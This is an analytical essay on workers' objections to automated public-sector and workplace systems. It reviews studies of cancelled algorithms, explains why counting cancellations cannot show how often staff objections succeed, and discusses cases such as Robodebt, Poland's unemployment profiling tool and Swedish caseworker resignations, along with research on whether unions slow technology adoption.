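Some translators and interpreters do work that the law reserves for qualified people. In federal cases brought by the US government, the Court Interpreters Act of 1978 directs judges to use a certified interpreter for people who can't follow proceedings in English, or another qualified interpreter if no certified one is reasonably available. Germany has had a law on court interpreters since 2023, but BDÜ (2026), an association of interpreters and translators, says that differences between the states' examinations have made it hard to implement. German law also sets fees for translation and interpreting ordered by courts and prosecutors, while most other clients can negotiate fees with the translator.

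US healthcare has a narrower requirement. Under a rule the federal health department issued in 2024, hospitals, insurers and others that receive its funding must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to services, or if accuracy is essential. The department can rewrite the rule without a vote in Congress, so the rule is less secure than the law on court interpreters.

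The health rule protects the jobs of people who check translations, a form of post-editing. It doesn't set their pay, but it gives them a power Harlequin's translators never had. If a reviewer finds a wrong dose in translated discharge instructions and refuses to approve them, the hospital can't lawfully send them out until a qualified person has reviewed them. The hospital can look for a more agreeable reviewer, and one who earns a few cents a line has a reason to approve quickly, so the protection also depends on how much time the hospital pays for.

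Patients suffer when review causes a delay. Someone who speaks a rare language may go home without written instructions because no reviewer was available that evening, even though software could have produced a good version in seconds. Hospitals could count the dangerous errors that reviewers correct. Review would be worth the wait if they found 20 in every 1,000 documents, but if they found one in 50,000, it would make more sense to give patients the machine version at once, clearly labelled, and send a checked copy the next day.

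## Counts of cancelled systems and cases where staff objections failed

Cedars-Sinai's doctors and Politico's journalists got software switched off, while Harlequin's translators lost their work to it. These few cases can't show which result is more typical. Three research teams have collected larger numbers of cancelled or contested systems, but none set out to study the people who work with the tools, so staff objections appear only within broader categories.

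### How the researchers counted

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned by September 2020. They asked researchers and campaigners in each country for examples, then searched news reports and government documents for more. Of the 61 systems, 31 were already in use when they were stopped. Another 18 were banned pre-emptively, many of them facial recognition systems.

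Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against systems that critics considered harmful. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the other 16 were still in use. The researchers took candidate cases from research on resistance to algorithms, three databases of AI incidents and conversations with experts, including an advocacy group that opposes surveillance. They preferred cases with enough public documents to build a timeline, and stopped adding cases when further ones raised no new themes.

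Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the owner's response. They read the 143 entries this found and kept the 91 in which the owner had abandoned an AI system. To reach projects that never made the news, they also surveyed people who build or manage AI. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five more that the respondent thought the organization should have abandoned but didn't.

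The two sources gave very different reasons. The table shows ranges because the paper's text and table give slightly different totals.

| Reason to abandon the system | Public incidents (of 91) | Practitioners' cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, employees, activists and others | 45–48 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, including poor performance | 23–26 | 14 |
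| Organizational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 3–10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

A lack of money, time or expertise contributed to about 4% of the public incidents but more than half of the practitioners' cases. The practitioners' survey covered only seventeen cases, too few for a precise estimate, and it reached people through professional networks, so its respondents may be unusual. But the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in what outsiders can see. A journalist can report a scandal without learning that the project had also run out of money. So when a tool disappears after a protest, cost is a plausible explanation even if nobody has mentioned it publicly.

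### Where staff appear in the counts

None of the three studies gives a separate figure for workers' opposition. Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to a cancellation, so one system can appear in several rows below.

| Factor in the cancellation | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
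| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |

Neither unions nor cost has its own row. Redden and colleagues mention unions among the civil society groups that brought legal challenges. "Legal action" includes both lawsuits and nine cases in which a city council passed a ban.

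Staff complaints could also be hidden in the first row. Illinois dropped a child-welfare tool in 2017 partly because it overloaded caseworkers by predicting too many cases of serious harm. If the caseworkers complained, their complaints would probably have reached the public as doubts about the tool's effectiveness. Los Angeles County dropped a similar tool after a trial with a false positive rate of 95%, but the county had tested it only on past reports, so no caseworker had to use it on a live case. Staff could have influenced only the Illinois decision by refusing to use the tool, although the two cancellations look alike in a table.

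Johnson and colleagues list 40 campaigns, but the short descriptions show professionals openly opposing a tool in only two. One is the Houston teachers' lawsuit. In the other, clinicians in New Zealand joined a political party in petitioning against software that adjusted surgical waiting lists in favour of Māori, Pasifika, rural and low-income patients. That petition could have hurt the patients the software moved up, so even a complete count of staff objections would mix very different causes.

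Professionals played other roles in some campaigns. In Missouri, home care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients, which legal aid groups and researchers used to estimate the effects of a proposed algorithm for allocating care. Outside researchers found that it would severely cut services for a large group of people. The state had published the algorithm before using it, so the nurses did not have to refuse anything. Police unions in the US, by contrast, lobbied against bans on facial recognition, a tool that many of its professional users wanted to keep and that accounts for about a quarter of the cancellations Redden and colleagues found.

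People outside a profession can also win back its members' freedom to use their own judgment. When British exam boards used an algorithm to set grades during the pandemic in 2020, students protested, and the boards replaced the algorithm's grades with ones based on teachers' assessments.

Quiet non-use is even harder to find. Chappidi and Singh classify low adoption during a trial as a development problem, not as feedback. Low adoption helped end three of the 12 abandoned projects in their survey: a chatbot for public assistance applications, an in-house language model and a tool for travel warnings during the pandemic. Only the person who described the travel tool also reported resistance from users. People may have refused the other two without telling anyone, or they may just have had no use for them, like the staff at Duke whose readmissions tool gradually fell out of use.

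The survey also includes some objections that failed. One of the five people whose organizations went ahead had warned a client that an AI system for extracting details from leases could invent facts, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

### Why cancelled systems cannot give a success rate

Suppose a researcher finds 60 cancelled tools and learns that staff had objected to 20 of them. Staff therefore objected to a third of the cancelled tools, but this doesn't show what share of objections led to a cancellation. The table below uses invented figures for three countries, each with 1,000 tools, where the researcher would find the same list of 60.

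| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that staff objected to | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, cancelled | 20 (50%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| Tools without objections | 960 | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, cancelled | 40 (4.2%) | 40 (5%) | 40 (6.7%) |

Half of the objections in Country A were followed by a cancellation, compared with only one in 20 in Country C. Tools in Country C were slightly more likely to survive if staff objected than if they didn't. The researcher can't tell these countries apart without counting the tools that are still running.

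Uneven press coverage makes the list more misleading. If the press reports 80% of the cancellations that follow a protest and 10% of the others, the researcher will find 16 that followed a protest and four that did not. Staff objections will then seem to have caused 80% of cancellations in all three countries.

Inventories of cancelled systems tend to overstate how often legal challenges succeed, because a lawsuit that failed would usually have left its system in place and so off the list. Redden and colleagues found ten legal challenges, of which eight succeeded, one was awaiting a decision, and one ended when the agency stopped the system before a court could review it.

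Johnson and colleagues did include systems that survived, which is an improvement. Of their 40 cases, 24 ended in abandonment, but this doesn't show that 60% of all campaigns succeed, because they chose campaigns that had left plenty of documents, and a complaint that a manager ignored rarely leaves any. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, so the policing software PredPol is included because Los Angeles gave it up, even though other cities kept their contracts. The company changed its name to Geolitica a month after losing Los Angeles, and another policing technology firm later bought some of its intellectual property.

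Cancellation is also a poor measure of what refusers achieve. A list of cancelled programmes would include South Korea's AI textbooks but not Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, which nearly all the judges in Pruss's study ignored. It would also omit cases where a union won the right to overrule a score. Some cancellations are only temporary. Chappidi and Singh excluded many suspensions because the system had come back, and several of the practitioners they surveyed expected their own abandoned projects to return when there was more time or staff.

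Even a complete count would not show whether objections cause cancellations. Staff are more likely to object to bad tools, and managers are more likely to drop them, so the cancellation rate in Country B might have been higher after objections even if managers ignored them. To learn more, a researcher would need a list of tools compiled as agencies adopted them, with the date and content of each objection and an independent measure of how well each tool worked. Amsterdam and Helsinki already publish registers of their algorithms. Adding staff objections would take little extra work and would let researchers track the ones that failed.

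### The warnings about Robodebt

Robodebt is among the 61 cancelled systems, but it was closer to a failure than a success for the staff who had objected to it. The scheme compared the earnings Australians had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the software spread the total evenly over the period.

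In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software counts that A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits and calculates a debt. Before Robodebt, an official might have asked her employer for pay records, but under the scheme she had to find them herself or accept the debt.

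Compliance staff could see what was wrong with the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had sent detailed concerns to the head of her department in early 2017. The Community and Public Sector Union, which represented staff at the agency, also criticized the scheme. The scheme continued until November 2019. Redden and colleagues point out that government reviews, press coverage and campaigners also failed to stop it during those years, so the staff were no less effective than other critics.

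A test case led the government to stop relying on averaged income alone, because it forced the government to get an answer about the scheme's legality, a question it had avoided for years. Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid first sued on behalf of a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, but the agency reduced her debt to zero, which left the court little to decide. They then brought a case for Deanna Amato. In September 2019, while that case was pending, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not support a debt. The government announced in November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and about a week later it consented to a court order that Amato's debt was invalid.

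Taylor and her colleagues had the knowledge that defenders of professional judgment expect front-line staff to have, but they had no way to make anyone act on it. They could not rule the debts unlawful as a judge could, and the scheme's promised savings gave their superiors a reason not to examine it closely. Their warnings later made it harder for officials to tell the commission that nobody could have known.

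Michigan used a similar system to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, and it reportedly produced 40,000 false accusations within two years. The state stopped using it for automatic fraud decisions in 2015, under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. In 2017 its legislature passed a law requiring people to make these decisions, which is a firmer guarantee of human judgment than a manager's promise.

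Managers may also discount objections because of who makes them. Kawakami and colleagues describe how developers and school districts often blame teachers' supposed incompetence when classroom software disappoints. A manager who thinks this way will take an objection as a sign that staff need more training.

### Officials in Poland and caseworkers in Sweden

Officials in Poland's labour offices could overrule their profiling tool but almost never did. From 2014 a computer scored each unemployed person's answers to a questionnaire and assigned one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help the person could get. Officials changed fewer than one profile in 100, according to ministry figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. In the Wisconsin bail trial, by comparison, the judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases.

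Panoptykon's explanations for the low rate of overrides included a lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. Both are plausible, since an official who changed a profile had to spend longer on the case and be ready to defend the change. But a low rate of overrides does not prove that officials deferred to the software. Some may have agreed with its profiles, and an official who wanted a different profile could get one by recording an answer differently, which would not show up as an override. A labour office could have tested this by asking officials to choose a profile for a random sample of people before the computer did. If their choices had differed from the computer's in 20% of cases but they had changed only 1% of profiles, the right to overrule it would have been mostly a formality.

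The profiling ended for other reasons, which Redden and colleagues list as a critical review by Poland's audit office and a successful legal challenge based on the constitutional right to privacy. As with Robodebt, an institution that could issue a ruling ended the system, and the people who used it every day had barely affected it.

In the Swedish municipality of Kungsbacka, most of the caseworkers handling social assistance resigned after managers decided to automate decisions on applications, following a model from the town of Trelleborg. A mass resignation is hard to ignore, and staff who give up their jobs show that their objections are sincere. But it also removes the people who know most about the tool's faults, which is Hirschman's worry about exit, and a municipality with a dozen vacancies has a stronger reason to buy software that needs fewer caseworkers. A threat to resign together,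 made before the municipality committed itself and tied to specific terms, would have put similar pressure on managers while keeping the caseworkers able to check what they got.

### Do unions slow down new technology?

Economists who study unions and technology avoid some of these problems because they start from workplaces rather than disputes, and so include workplaces where no dispute arose. But unionized workplaces tend to be larger and older and to pay more, and each of these can affect whether an employer automates. If large factories have both more unions and more robots, a simple comparison will make it look as if unions lead employers to automate.

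*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019), by Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, uses a 2016 survey of German employers to compare workplaces with and without works councils. These are elected bodies that represent the staff of a single workplace, and German law gives them a say over some new technology. After adjustment for measured differences, workplaces with a council had less digital technology. But councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests that staff representatives redirect technology towards jobs that people are glad to be relieved of. The adjustment can't account for differences the survey didn't measure, though. Employees may be more likely to elect a council when they already distrust management, and that distrust could itself slow the adoption of technology.

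Legal thresholds can help isolate the effect of employee representation. In many European countries, employees gain the right to a representative body once a workplace reaches a certain size. If the threshold is 50, workplaces with 48 and 52 employees should be similar except for that right. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2022), in *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice*, studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and data analytics. They also compared workplaces around such thresholds and did not find that representation held back the use of technology. A weakness of this method is that an employer who wants to avoid a works council can stop hiring at 49 employees.

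Close union elections allow a third comparison, because a US workplace where 51% of employees voted for a union should resemble one where 49% did, but only the first gets a union. Bradley, Kim and Tian used this comparison in *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017) and found that firms produced 8.7% fewer patents three years after a union win, and that those patents were less influential. The economist Brigham Frandsen has since shown that close union elections are not as random as they look, because both sides can influence who narrowly wins. Patents also measure what a firm invents rather than what it buys, so a fall in patents is weak evidence of whether nurses could keep out a triage score that their hospital buys from a vendor.

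Together these studies give little support to the idea that organized staff generally block new technology. The German result is the most relevant to professionals because it shows selective acceptance, but its data come from 2016. The European data on robots and analytics predate today's language models. Factory robots also differ from a tool that advises a nurse or a judge, since a robot works whether or not the staff trust it.

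Hospitals would be a good place to repeat the comparison of close elections. Researchers could compare hospitals where nurses narrowly won or lost a union vote, recording every AI tool each one bought, changed or dropped over the next five years. If unionized hospitals bought as many tools as the others but dropped more of the ones that later failed an accuracy test, that would be much better evidence that professional refusal works than any list of cancelled systems. If they dropped accurate and inaccurate tools at the same rate, the nurses would have gained power over which tools their hospitals use without improving the selection.
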